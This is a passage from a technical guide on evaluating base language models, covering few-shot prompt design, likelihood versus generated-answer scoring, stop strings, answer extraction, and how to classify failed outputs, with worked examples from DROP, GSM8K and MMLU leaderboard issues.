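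The CMath scores count against this explanation, because the same kind of prompt raised them by 11 points even though the model could have run on there too. The team used customised extraction for its benchmarks, and a rule that takes the first answer would ignore any text after it, but the paper doesn't establish that CMath had such a rule. Another possible explanation is that the MGSM demonstrations gave their answers without a box. The model would then have copied that format, and a program looking for a box would have found nothing, even if the model had stopped in the right place. Reading a few dozen outputs would show which explanation is right.

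A prompt for a base model should label each question and each answer, and end with the answer label. The question label can then also serve as the stop string.

### Choosing the demonstrations

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, uses five demonstrations for each task and separates them with two line breaks. The demonstrations are hand-picked so that the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, because a model might otherwise learn from the prompt that the answer is usually A.

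Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested the effect of giving all five demonstrations the same correct letter. On three hard subjects, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell about 6 points, from 41.0% with ordinary demonstrations to 34.7% when the letter was always A, and rose slightly when it was always B or C. The paper reports a much larger drop, from 62.4% to 34.7%, but the 62.4% is the model's accuracy across all 57 subjects of the benchmark. Balanced examples are still a sensible precaution.

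Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared many test set-ups on 26 base models, each with 2 billion parameters and trained on one of four European languages. They preferred set-ups in which scores rose during training and were clearly above chance, and in which the models' ranking changed little between checkpoints. Set-ups with five demonstrations did better than otherwise identical set-ups with none in 70% of comparisons. Testing each task with several differently worded prompts also helped, probably because a single wording may suit one model and not another.

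### How likelihood scoring works

In likelihood scoring, the software puts a candidate answer after the prompt and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens:

score(answer) = sum over its tokens of log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

For each candidate answer, the software calculates the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly that answer next. It then picks the candidate with the highest value.

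Suppose the prompt ends with "Question: What causes the tides? Answer:" and the candidates are "wind" and "the Moon's gravity". In this made-up example, each word is one token, and the model gives "wind" a probability of 0.10. It gives "the" 0.3, then "Moon's" 0.4, then "gravity" 0.5, so the whole phrase has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06. The wrong answer scores higher because it is shorter, and every extra token lowers the product.

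Evaluators have two common remedies. They can divide the score by the number of characters in the answer, or they can compare the answer's probability with the probability it would have without the question. Suppose that after "Answer:" alone, "wind" has a probability of 0.001 and "the Moon's gravity" has 0.000002. The results, in natural logarithms, are:

| Method | "wind" | "the Moon's gravity" | Choice |
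|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −2.30 | −2.81 | wind |
| Divided by characters (4 and 18) | −0.58 | −0.16 | the Moon's gravity |
| Compared with no question | 4.61 | 10.31 | the Moon's gravity |

Dividing by the number of tokens is worse because models split text into tokens differently. According to *Beyond Metrics* (2024), two models can then get different scores even if they assign the same likelihood to every piece of text. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes avoids this problem.

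The choice of correction is partly arbitrary. Gu and colleagues tried four versions on 15 models and chose one for each benchmark. On average, the chosen version scored within about a point of each model's best version. This supports their standard, but it doesn't make scores comparable between two laboratories that used different corrections.

### The letter or the text

The tides example uses the cloze format, in which the evaluator scores the text of each answer and the prompt doesn't list the alternatives. The evaluator can instead list the options in the prompt as A and B and score only the letters. If the model gives A a probability of 0.30 and B 0.45, the evaluator counts B as its answer. Each letter is one token long, so the scores need no correction for length. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) also argues for letters because the score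 of an answer's text can reflect how common the phrase is in general, not just how likely it is as an answer.

But scoring by letter works only if the model can follow the format, and many base models can't. Biderman and colleagues tested the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, most with four options. It got 72.4% when scored on the answer text and 26.5% when scored on the letters, about what guessing would give. They looked at what the model wrote on similar tests and concluded that it was failing to follow the task and format. They remark that if letters had been the standard when this model came out, its developers might have concluded that the training data was garbage. So a test score can understate a model's knowledge even when the model doesn't have to write anything.

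For strong models, the text score is too low. Gu and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on the harder ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with text. Some questions make sense only when the model can see the options, and an answer like "none of the above" is meaningless without them.

A model can move from one group to the other during training. On MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, OLMo-7B-0424 scored at chance with letters until it had seen about 400 billion tokens, while its text score was already rising. After that, the letter score overtook the text score. Someone who looked only at the letter score would have mistaken this for a sudden gain in knowledge, when the model had mostly learned to use the answer format. Gu and colleagues therefore run both versions and report the higher score. *OPEN-1B* (2026) still follows this rule, but to save computation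 it tests MMLU and some other benchmarks with letters only.

Qian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about model size. Text scoring won 76% of its comparisons for the 2-billion-parameter models but 61% for three models of 7 to 9 billion, while the share won by letters rose from 20% to 38%. They could compare the formats in only two languages, and they call the evidence on the larger models suggestive. In one example, two reasonable-looking set-ups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. The set-ups differed in several ways, so we can't attribute the reversal to format alone.

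Luan and colleagues also tried scoring the answer text instead of the letter on their own small models. They again used Kendall's τ to measure how well the MMLU score tracked the progress of training. With text scoring, τ rose from 0.64 to 0.85 for the 1-billion-parameter models and from 0.80 to 0.83 for the 2-billion-parameter models.

Another problem with scoring letters is that models tend to favour particular positions. When Alzahrani and colleagues moved every correct MMLU answer to A, Llama 2 7B's score rose from 41.8% to 66.4%, and when they moved them all to D, it fell to 23.4%. Text scoring nearly removes this bias because the prompt contains no list of options, but it lowered the score of Yi-34B, the strongest model they tested, from 73.4% to 49.3%. As a compromise, they recommend listing the options in the prompt but scoring their text. This reduced the bias for most models, though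 they concede that it does not make rankings fully robust.

### The dispute over MMLU scores

In 2023 these details caused a public argument. Users of Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the testing software. The benchmark's original program, from Berkeley, compared the probabilities of the four letters, and Meta used an adapted version. Stanford's HELM software had the model generate a letter. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, which then scored each letter together with the full text of its answer.

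Hugging Face ran all three programs on the same models, each with five demonstrations:

| Base model | Letter likelihood (Berkeley) | Generated letter (HELM) | Likelihood of letter and text (Harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B led by a wide margin under the first two programs and came second to Falcon 40B under the third. The prompts also differed slightly, for instance in whether they named the subject, but such changes usually move scores by far less than LLaMA 65B's gap of about 15 points. Alzahrani and colleagues found that removing the subject's name moved MMLU scores by less than a point. EleutherAI's contributors have since changed the Harness to match the original method.

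The argument is usually used to show why papers should report their methods, but the table is also relevant to run-on outputs. For all eight models tested, generating a letter and comparing the likelihoods of letters gave scores within 2.4 points of each other. The largest disagreement was between two kinds of likelihood scoring. When the answer is a single letter and five demonstrations have shown the format, a base model has little opportunity to go wrong before it answers, and the scorer can ignore whatever comes after. Generated answers cause problems mainly when they are longer.

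### What likelihood scoring cannot test

Many benchmarks need longer answers. When a model solves a competition problem in writing, each intermediate result becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next step. Likelihood scoring leaves out these steps and measures the probability the model assigns to the letter or final number straight after "Answer:". A model that would reach the right result in ten written steps may be unable to predict it at that point, so a low score doesn't show that it can't reason. The method also can't show whether the model would have produced the answer without seeing it among the candidates, or whether a program it wrote would run.

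Evaluators can get some information about such tasks by scoring a whole reference solution. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* does this for mathematics and code using bits per byte. This is the negative base-2 logarithm of the correct answer's probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes, and lower is better. For "the Moon's gravity", with a probability of 0.06 and a length of 18 bytes, it is about 0.23. Bits per byte changes gradually during training, while accuracy stays at zero until the model gets its first answers right.

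A model can assign a low probability to the reference solution because it favors another correct method, or a high probability to a solution it could not produce unaided. *Olmo 3* (2025) therefore checked bits per byte, which measures this probability, and found that small models' rankings on it agreed with their rankings on a harder set of tests that includes generated answers. This supports using bits per byte to choose between training recipes, but not to estimate the percentage of problems a model will solve.

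Likelihood scores and generated scores are not comparable even on the same questions. Suppose a model can answer 40% of a set of four-option questions and would have to guess the rest. Under likelihood scoring it gets a quarter of the rest right by luck, so it scores 40 + 60/4 = 55%. Now suppose the same model writes its answers and doesn't guess, and a tenth of its outputs are non-answers, spread evenly over the questions. It scores 40 × 0.9 = 36%.

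Part of this gap is easy to remove. Qian and colleagues describe a standard adjustment that sets chance to zero, (score − chance) / (1 − chance), which turns the 55% back into 40%. The other 4 points are still missing because likelihood scoring compares only the listed candidates, which makes a non-answer impossible even if the model was much more likely to write something else. Hugging Face illustrates this with a model that ranks the right letter first among the four but would have written "Zygote". The Berkeley method gives the model the point, but HELM doesn't.

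Real differences between the two kinds of score are less regular than in this example. Biderman and colleagues cite research by Lyu and colleagues in which likelihood-based and generated results on multiple-choice benchmarks disagreed, and no fixed correction can turn one kind of score into the other. When a benchmark lists answer options, an evaluator can run both tests on the same model. If the model scores well by likelihood but poorly on generated answers, the next step is to read the outputs, because the software may have cut the text off in the wrong place or extracted the wrong answer.

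## Stopping the output and extracting the answer

A stop string works by plain text matching. After each new token, the testing software searches what the model has written since the end of the prompt. If it finds the stop string, it ends the output and normally deletes the string. The search has to exclude the prompt because a few-shot prompt already contains the question label several times.

The question label can serve as the stop string if it opens each demonstration, as in Luan and colleagues' prompt. If each demonstration opens with a passage to read, the passage label comes first, and software that stopped only at "Question:" would keep a whole invented passage after the answer.

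An evaluator can also use the separator between demonstrations as a stop string. In EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, the default separator is a blank line, according to the *Task Configuration Reference*. Stopping at a blank line works for one-paragraph answers, but it cuts off the rest of the solution when a model leaves a blank line between steps.

Suppose a model explains its answer to the ticket question a little more fully and then runs on:

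```
Multiply the price by the number of tickets: 5 x 9 = 45. The answer is 45.

Question: Anna reads 12 pages a day. How many does she read in 3 days?
Answer: 3 x 12 = 36. The answer is 36.
```

The stop string decides how much of this reaches the extraction rule, which here takes the last number:

| Stop string | What remains | Last number |
|---|---|---|
| "Question:" | the whole answer | 45 |
| blank line | the whole answer | 45 |
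| full stop | the answer as far as "5 x 9 = 45" | 45 |
| colon | "Multiply the price by the number of tickets" | none |
| "Problem:" | the answer and the invented exercise | 36 |

Stopping at the colon cuts the output too early, and stopping at "Problem:" doesn't cut it at all because that string never appears. Stopping at the full stop gives the right result only because the price is a whole number of dollars. If a ticket cost 9.50 dollars, the output would end at "5 x 9" and the rule would take 9 as the answer.

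A sensible stop string can still fail because of the software. EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* warns that if the evaluator puts the code for a line break (a backslash and an n) in single quotes in the Harness's settings files, the program looks for those two characters literally. Models hardly ever write them, so the output continues past the line break. Double quotes solve the problem. According to EleutherAI's *Releases*, version 0.4.0 of the Harness also had a bug in its handling of stop strings that sometimes cut outputs too early.

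An evaluator can check a stop string before running any model by searching the benchmark's answers for it. The software would cut short every correct answer that contains the string. This check takes a minute and would have prevented part of the trouble with DROP.

### DROP and the full stop

The DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs) benchmark tests whether a model can find facts in an English passage and then count, sort or calculate with them. Hugging Face added it to its leaderboard of open models in 2023. Three weeks later, according to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, the company was investigating the results because the overwhelming majority of models had scored below 10 out of 100. Only a few had DROP scores in line with their average on the leaderboard's older tests.

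The score in question is F1, which compares the words of the output with the words of the correct answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the output's words that also occur in the correct answer. Recall is the share of the correct answer's words that occur in the output. The scoring program normalises both texts before comparing them, so differences such as a stray comma don't count.

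In one case the correct answer was 10, and the model wrote:

```
10

Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360
```

This is a run-on output, with an invented passage after the correct answer. The program normalised it as follows:

1. It split the text at separators such as spaces and hyphens. Line breaks were not on its list, so "10", the two line breaks and "Passage:" stayed together as one piece.
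2. It removed punctuation, which took the colon off that piece.
3. It rewrote every piece that was a number in a standard form. The correct answer, 10, became 10.0, and 2011 became 2011.0. The piece that began with 10 also contained a word, so the program left it alone.
4. It removed articles and the remaining whitespace. This finally separated "10" from "passage", but the step that rewrites numbers was already over.

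The output now consisted of the words 10, passage, 2011.0, census, recorded, population and 1001360.0. The correct answer was the single word 10.0. The program compares words as text, so "10" did not match "10.0", and with no words in common, the F1 score was zero.

Fixing the normalisation would have recovered only a quarter of the full score, because the invented passage would still have lowered precision. If "10" had become "10.0", one of the seven words would have matched, giving a precision of 1/7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.25.

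The software had let the model write that passage because the stop string was a full stop. Hugging Face examined five models more closely with a team from Zeno, which makes tools for exploring test results. None of the five had correctly answered any question with a decimal answer, and good models that wrote long outputs had lower F1 scores. The full stop explains both findings. When the answer was 12.25, the software stopped the model at "12". When a model imitated the demonstrations well, it ended its answer with a blank line, and the software let it continue until the first full stop in the next passage, which the model had invented. If the correct answer was 10, a model that ignored the layout and wrote "10." would have received full marks.

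The team then cut each saved output at its first line break and recalculated the scores. The DROP results now agreed well with the models' other results. The cut also fixed the normalisation fault, since "10" on its own converts to 10.0. Cutting at a line break suits DROP because the answers are numbers or short phrases, but it would remove everything after the first line of a worked arithmetic solution.

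Recalculating the scores could not recover the missing decimals, because the models had never generated the digits after the point. In 10% of cases, the correct answer was a decimal and the output matched it up to the point. Of the remaining outputs, 40% ended in a number that the software might have cut off. Counting the normalisation faults as well, Hugging Face estimated that it would have to re-run more than half of the examples. The last full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP.

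Re-running them with the existing program would not have been enough either, because the Harness followed DROP's official scoring code very closely and the normalisation fault would have recurred. DROP dates from 2019, a year before GPT-3, and its scoring rules were probably not written for run-on outputs. Hugging Face therefore removed the benchmark from the leaderboard until there was a new version of the scoring.

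### GSM8K and the colon

In 2024 the same leaderboard had trouble with GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems. Its stop list contained ":", "Question:" and "Question". The colon was presumably there to catch labels, but ordinary explanations also contain colons, so it could cut off a model's answer early.

A user in the forum thread *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method* gives the example of a problem about finding the average of three typing speeds. The model solved it correctly, ending with 52, but the software cut the solution off after "divide by 3:", just before the calculation. The model got no point, and a last-number rule would have extracted 3 as the answer.

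ArkaAbacus, in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, compared scores with and without the colon in the list:

| Model | With the colon | Without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 85.8% | 90.9% | 5.1 |
| Smaug-Llama-3-70B | 67.8% | 88.9% | 21.1 |

Smaug is a version of Llama 3 that Abacus.AI tuned further. Under the leaderboard's rule it trailed Meta's own tuned version by 18 points, so readers of the table would have thought the extra tuning had badly damaged its arithmetic. When the colon was no longer a stop string, it trailed by 2. Both models are tuned, so a bad stop string can also harm models that would have stopped by themselves.

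The leaderboard's maintainers already knew about the fault. They replied that they had frozen their version of the Harness a year earlier so that every model would face the same set-up. They thought the overall ranking should be fair because the old version helped on some tasks and hurt on others. In the thread about typing speeds, they added that they wanted anyone to be able to reproduce their scores and lacked the computing power to re-run more than 6,000 models at once. They agreed that the leaderboard needed an upgrade and were preparing one.

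The reproducibility argument is good, because changing the rule only for new models would have made their scores impossible to compare with old ones. The fairness argument is weaker. The maintainers themselves say the fault tends to affect wordier models, so applying the same rule to every model still penalizes some more than others for how they write. The penalty was four times as large for Smaug as for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

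It is much cheaper to stop too late than too early. An evaluator can shorten a long output at any time from the saved file, as Hugging Face did with DROP, but has to generate a truncated one again. When in doubt, it is better to use a long, specific stop string, such as a line break followed by "Question:", to save everything, and to make any finer cut during scoring. The price is computing time, because some run-on outputs will continue to the length limit. (Researchers who want to read the extra examples switch stop strings off on purpose.)

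### How much a perfect cut recovers

Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, measured how much models' scores drop when they don't stop after the answer in code completion, where a model sees the code before and after a gap and must write the missing piece. The main benchmark, Delulu, has 1,950 such gaps in seven programming languages. It is scored by exact match, ignoring spacing, so a model that fills the gap correctly and then adds another line gets no credit.

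The team scored every output twice, once as written and once cut to the number of lines in the correct answer. They did this before and after fine-tuning the models on about 100,000 gaps from real code. Each training text ended exactly where its gap ended.

| Model | Before tuning, as written | Before tuning, cut | After tuning, as written | After tuning, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 45.7 | 52.0 | 58.5 | 59.2 |
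| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.8 | 48.8 | 61.4 | 61.8 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 43.9 | 48.2 | 59.3 | 59.6 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 23.6 | 46.2 | 58.7 | 58.8 |

Cutting the outputs raised the two Qwen models' scores by 6.3 and 6.0 points before tuning, but by only 0.7 and 0.4 afterwards. Both models were already instruction-tuned, though the paper calls them base models, meaning that they had not yet had this particular tuning. StarCoder2 and CodeLlama, which are base models in the usual sense, show the same pattern. Cutting almost doubled CodeLlama's score and narrowed its gap with StarCoder2, the higher scorer, from 20 points to 2.

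Tuning raised CodeLlama's score by 35.1 points when the team scored its outputs as written, but by 12.6 points when they cut the outputs both before and after tuning. So roughly two thirds of the apparent improvement came from the model learning where to stop.

On two other benchmarks, which ask for blocks of code, cutting the outputs to length reverses the result. On one of them, tuning raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 13.4 to 32.9 without the cut, but with the cut the untuned model scored 37.6 and the tuned model still scored 32.9. With the cut, the other two 7-billion-parameter models also scored lower on both benchmarks after tuning. Erfanian and colleagues write that the tuned models still do better on every benchmark after cutting, but their own figures contradict this. The training gaps were typically one line long, so tuning may have taught the models to write too little when an answer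 needs several lines.

The team also tuned models on the same gaps with DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer a good completion over a bad one, but this did not reliably teach them to stop. On one set of code blocks, the 3-billion-parameter DPO model still gained 9 points when its output was cut.

These models saw no demonstrations, so the extra text was more code, not another example. The cut also relies on the length of the correct answer, which is unknown in ordinary use, so the figures give an upper limit on what better stopping could achieve. In few-shot question answering, an evaluator can do something similar without consulting the correct answer, by cutting the output where the next question label appears.

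### First match, last match or marked answer

After cutting the output, the program still has to find the answer. Here is what several rules extract from three of the outputs to the original ticket prompt: the clean answer, the run-on output with Anna's reading, and the non-answer about bus seats. No stop string was used.

| Extraction rule | Clean answer | Run-on output | Non-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
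| First number | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Last number | 45 | 36 | 12 |
| First number after "The answer is" | 45 | 45 | 12 |
| Last number after "The answer is" | 45 | 36 | 12 |
| Number in a box | none | none | none |
| Cut at "Question:", then last number | 45 | 45 | none |

Taking the first number fails on worked solutions because they begin with the numbers in the problem. Taking the first marked answer gets the right answer from the run-on output, but it also accepts the 12 from the bus exercise as an answer about tickets. When a model gives 14 and then corrects it to 45, this rule returns 14. The box rule finds nothing because the demonstrations never used a box.

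Only the method in the last row gives the correct result for all three outputs, including the one that should yield no answer. Cutting first also makes it safe to use the last match, because any later answer in the remaining text is the model's correction and not the solution to another problem. A good general rule is to cut at the question label and then take the last marked answer.

Small details of the pattern also matter. EleutherAI's *Filters*, a guide to how the Harness extracts answers, gives a basic example that looks for "The answer is" followed by any run of digits, full stops and commas. In the clean ticket answer, this pattern captures "45.", including the full stop that ends the sentence, so an exact comparison with "45" fails unless the scorer strips punctuation. The guide's GSM8K example avoids this problem by requiring the last character to be a digit. Neither pattern would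 match "The answer is $45", because neither allows for a dollar sign.

The Harness can apply several extraction rules to the same outputs and report a score for each without generating the outputs again, so comparing a strict rule with a lenient one is quick. If the lenient score is much higher, either the model is giving correct answers in the wrong form or the lenient rule is picking up correct numbers by accident, and reading the outputs will show which. ArkaAbacus found that lenient matching in the newer Harness raised Smaug's GSM8K score by another 2%.

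### Current rules for GSM8K

The Harness has dropped the colon that caused the trouble in 2024. In the GSM8K example in its guide, the model writes 64 solutions to each problem, and the program extracts the number after "The answer is" from each. It then reports separate scores for the first solution, the most common answer among the first 8, and the most common answer among all 64. Voting may give some protection against run-on outputs even if the program takes the last number in each output, because the invented problems will often differ between solutions and their answers will rarely agree.

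Lighteval, Hugging Face's testing program, has run GSM8K with five demonstrations, "Question:" as the only stop string and a limit of 256 tokens. One recorded output is for the same problem about typing speeds. The model answered 34 instead of the correct 52, left a blank line and wrote "Question:", at which point the program stopped it. The program then extracted 34, the answer the model had actually given, and marked it wrong.

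Other tools look for different marks. XTuner's default mode accepts only a number after four hash signs, as in GSM8K's own solutions, and otherwise returns nothing. EvalScope prompts the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The demonstrations for a base model have to contain whichever mark the tool looks for.

The project page of EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* recommends trying ten questions first and reading the outputs to make sure that extraction and scoring work. This advice is for commercial chat models, but it is just as useful for base models. Reading ten outputs will reveal a fault that affects most answers but will often miss a rarer one. If a fault affects 5% of outputs, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten shows it. Reading 60 outputs reduces that chance to about 5%. The colon lowered Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score by about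 5 points, so ten outputs could easily have looked fine.

### How often extraction finds nothing

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) counted parse failures for 36 models on 15 benchmarks. They asked each model to end its response with "Final answer:" and the answer, then searched for those words. The models were all instruction-tuned and saw no demonstrations, and each response could run to 2,048 tokens, so the failures are little evidence about run-on outputs. They do show that extraction can be unreliable even for models trained to follow instructions.

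These are the failure rates, in percent, on five of the benchmarks, including GPQA, a very hard multiple-choice test in science:

| Model | MMLU | GPQA | DROP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 9.0 | 36.4 | 53.0 | 28.1 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6 | 25.2 | 7.7 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.1 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
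| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1.6 | 51.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1 | 83.0 | 39.7 | 6.3 | 54.1 |

Larger models usually had fewer failures, but there were exceptions. Llama-3 70B failed on 92.1% of MATH problems, five times as often as the 8-billion-parameter version. A model's result on one benchmark also doesn't predict its result on another. EuroLLM 1.7B almost never produced a readable answer on MMLU, but did for nearly 94% of GSM8K problems.

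To count the correct answers among those lost, the team had another language model, Nemotron-Super, judge every response. Human annotators checked 3,212 of its verdicts and agreed with 97.5% of them. By this measure, parse failures lowered Llama-3 70B's score by 71.5 points on MATH and 24.2 points on GSM8K. Dividing these losses by the failure rates shows that about 78% of the model's unreadable responses on MATH and 95% on GSM8K were correct. For Llama-3 1B on MATH, the share was only about 30%. An unreadable response was thus more likely to be correct if it came from a strong model.

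Scores can be wrong even when few responses fail to parse. On DROP, the program found an answer in practically every response from Gemma-3 27B, but the model still scored 31.1 points too low. The losses came from the next step, where the program compares the extracted text with the reference answer. Models often wrote more than the reference contained, and the comparison rejected or marked down the longer version. On the multiple-choice tests, Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points, and parse failures caused only half a point of that loss.

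Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues propose replacing the rules with a small model trained to judge whether a response agrees with the correct answer. It has 210 million parameters and learned from about a million of Nemotron-Super's verdicts. The percentages below show how often each method agreed with those verdicts on the test questions:

| Type of benchmark | Extraction rule | Rule, with the judge for parse failures only | Judge for everything |
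|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 90.5 | 97.7 |
| Answers taken from a passage | 73.0 | 75.2 | 89.2 |
| Mathematics | 87.3 | 89.9 | 93.9 |

Sending only the parse failures to the judge improved results by 2 or 3 points. Most of the improvement came from having it also re-grade answers that the rule had extracted and marked wrong.

An evaluator who uses such a judge should still use stop strings to cut off the invented examples first. Even Nemotron-Super had trouble with long responses that contained several plausible answers, which caused 22% of its disagreements with the human annotators. Run-on outputs also contain several answers, and the small judge's training data included no few-shot outputs from base models.

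Demanding a stricter format is a poor alternative. Telling the models to write only "Final answer:" and the answer, with no reasoning before it, reduced average accuracy on GSM8K from 73.6% to 43.1%. The drop on MMLU was less than 3 points, so the loss is greatest where a model needs to work through intermediate steps.

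## Telling a missing answer from a wrong one

When a scoring program marks an output wrong or finds nothing to score, the model may have made a mistake, given the right answer in a form the program missed, or never tried the question. To find out how often each happens, the evaluator has to sort the outputs into classes.

The table gives one example of each class, using the ticket prompt. The right answer is 45, the two demonstrations have the answers 24 and 8, and the program takes the last number in the output.

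| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | 5 x 9 = 45. The answer is 45. |
| Wrong | 5 + 9 = 14. The answer is 14. |
| Right answer lost in extraction | 5 x 9 = 45. The answer is 45. (Then a new exercise, from which the program takes 36.) |
| Non-answer | Question: A bus has 40 seats and 28 are taken. How many are free? |
| Refusal | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. |
| Empty output | (no text) |
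| Cut at the length limit | One ticket costs 9 dollars. Two tickets cost 18 dollars. Three |
| Copied from a demonstration | 4 x 6 = 24. The answer is 24. |

An empty output is also a non-answer, but it belongs in a separate category because it often has a different cause, such as a prompt that already looks finished.

Some outputs fit more than one class, so the order of the checks matters. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of formal argument, checks failed answers first for truncation, then for a missing answer section, correct content in the wrong layout, and unreadable lines, in that order. With a base model and no stop string, this order would put most run-on outputs in the truncated class, because they continue long past the answer until they reach the length limit. A better method is to cut the output at the first new question label, look for an answer in what remains, and call the output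 truncated only if there is none.

In an earlier paper, *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (CaLM), Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) classified errors differently. They tested 28 models on questions about cause and effect and listed 12 types of error. They counted how often five of these occurred: empty responses, failure to follow the instructions, repetition, text in the wrong language, and the same answer to every question. They illustrated the other seven, such as calculation errors and contradictions, with examples.

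Their repetition class covers outputs in which the model invents or repeats questions. In their example, the model is asked whether a causal effect can be identified from a graph. It answers "Yes", writes a similar question about the same graph, answers that with "Yes" too, and repeats it. The correct answer to the original question was "No", so the output is both a run-on and a wrong answer. A repetition rate therefore doesn't show how many questions a model answered, or how many it got right.

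The rates do show a large difference between base and tuned models. Ada, babbage, curie and davinci are four sizes of GPT-3:

| Base model | Repetition | Tuned version | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 40.9% | text-ada-001 | 5.1% |
| babbage | 41.1% | text-babbage-001 | 3.9% |
| curie | 52.3% | text-curie-001 | 2.8% |
| davinci | 40.7% | text-davinci-001 | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 26.9% | Llama 2 70B chat | 17.5% |

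These are averages over eight kinds of prompt, some without demonstrations. When the prompt contained one or three demonstrations, or a worked example of the reasoning, some models answered in the standard form and then began writing their own questions. Chen and colleagues call this an "imitation game". One or three demonstrations also made most models better at following the required format, so removing them to prevent the extra questions would lead to more format errors.

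### Save the output and the reason it ended

Before scoring, the evaluator saves the prompt, the raw output, the extracted answer, the reference answer and the reason generation ended for each question. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, kept the response, the extracted and reference answers, and the scorer's diagnostic messages, so a program could sort the errors across the whole test.

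Evaluators are most likely to leave out the reason the output ended. Suppose the stop string is "Question:" and the model begins its output with that label, followed by the exercise about bus seats. The software stops at the label and deletes it, so the saved output is empty. The saved output would also be empty if the model had produced the end-of-text token straight away, and only the recorded reason distinguishes the two cases. Some software reports both as "stop", but the evaluator can then rerun a few of these questions without the stop string.

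The reason for a parse failure also matters. *ISA-Bench* (2026) asks models to write programs for unusual machines, and on one of them 88.7% of first attempts ended in a parse error. The benchmark divides these errors by cause. Some models had used up their output limit on reasoning and never wrote a program, while others had written one in the wrong format, for instance inside code-block markers. A higher limit might help with the first problem but would not fix the second. *PetriBench* (2026) also reports parse failures separately from responses cut off at the limit.

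A length limit can affect some questions more than others. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, asked five models the same questions in English and Norwegian and checked the responses for truncation. A noticeable share ended mid-sentence, and most of these were in Norwegian. When prompt and response were both in Norwegian, the responses had about a fifth fewer words than the all-English ones but 31% more tokens, and the limit applies to tokens. An evaluator comparing languages would need to check the truncation rate in each.

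### Search for the prompt's markers, then read a sample

Next, the evaluator searches each output for the labels in the prompt, here "Question:" and "Answer:", and notes where the first one appears. A question label after an answer indicates a run-on output, and Fernandes and colleagues found the bar-exam questions invented by a model this way. A question label at the very start usually means a non-answer, but some models repeat the posed question before answering it, so the program should compare the text after the label with the posed question before classifying the output.

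Finding copied answers requires a separate check, in which the program compares each wrong answer with those in the demonstrations. *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can read simulated physics measurements, usually after three demonstrations. In early trials, models sometimes copied an answer from the demonstrations instead of working out a new one. The team then made sure that no posed question had the same answer as a demonstration, so that copying could not earn points.

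A match with an answer in the demonstrations does not prove copying, since a model could also reach 24 by its own mistake. Changing the demonstrations for a few questions should show whether the model copied, because a copied answer will change with them. Copying is easier to detect when the value is unusual. CaLM's formatting instructions contained the sample value 0.1234. Chen and colleagues counted 61 cases in which a model gave this number for every question in a task, and even GPT-4 returned it repeatedly.

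A search finds only the faults the evaluator thought of, so someone also has to read a random sample of outputs. The sample should include outputs that the program marked correct, because a wrong answer can earn a point by accident. If 20 of 200 sampled outputs are non-answers, the true share is probably between 7% and 15%. That range is narrow enough to show whether the problem matters, but too wide for comparing two models whose scores differ by 2 points.

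### Classify all the outputs

Simple rules can handle an empty output, or an output that contains a single answer and nothing after it. An evaluator can use another language model to judge the rest.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how often base models try to answer at all. They gave six models 500 questions from MATH, without demonstrations, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The judge labelled an output 1 if it attempted to answer the question, however incompletely or inaccurately, and 0 if it did not, for instance if the text was irrelevant. The answering rate is the share of outputs labelled 1.

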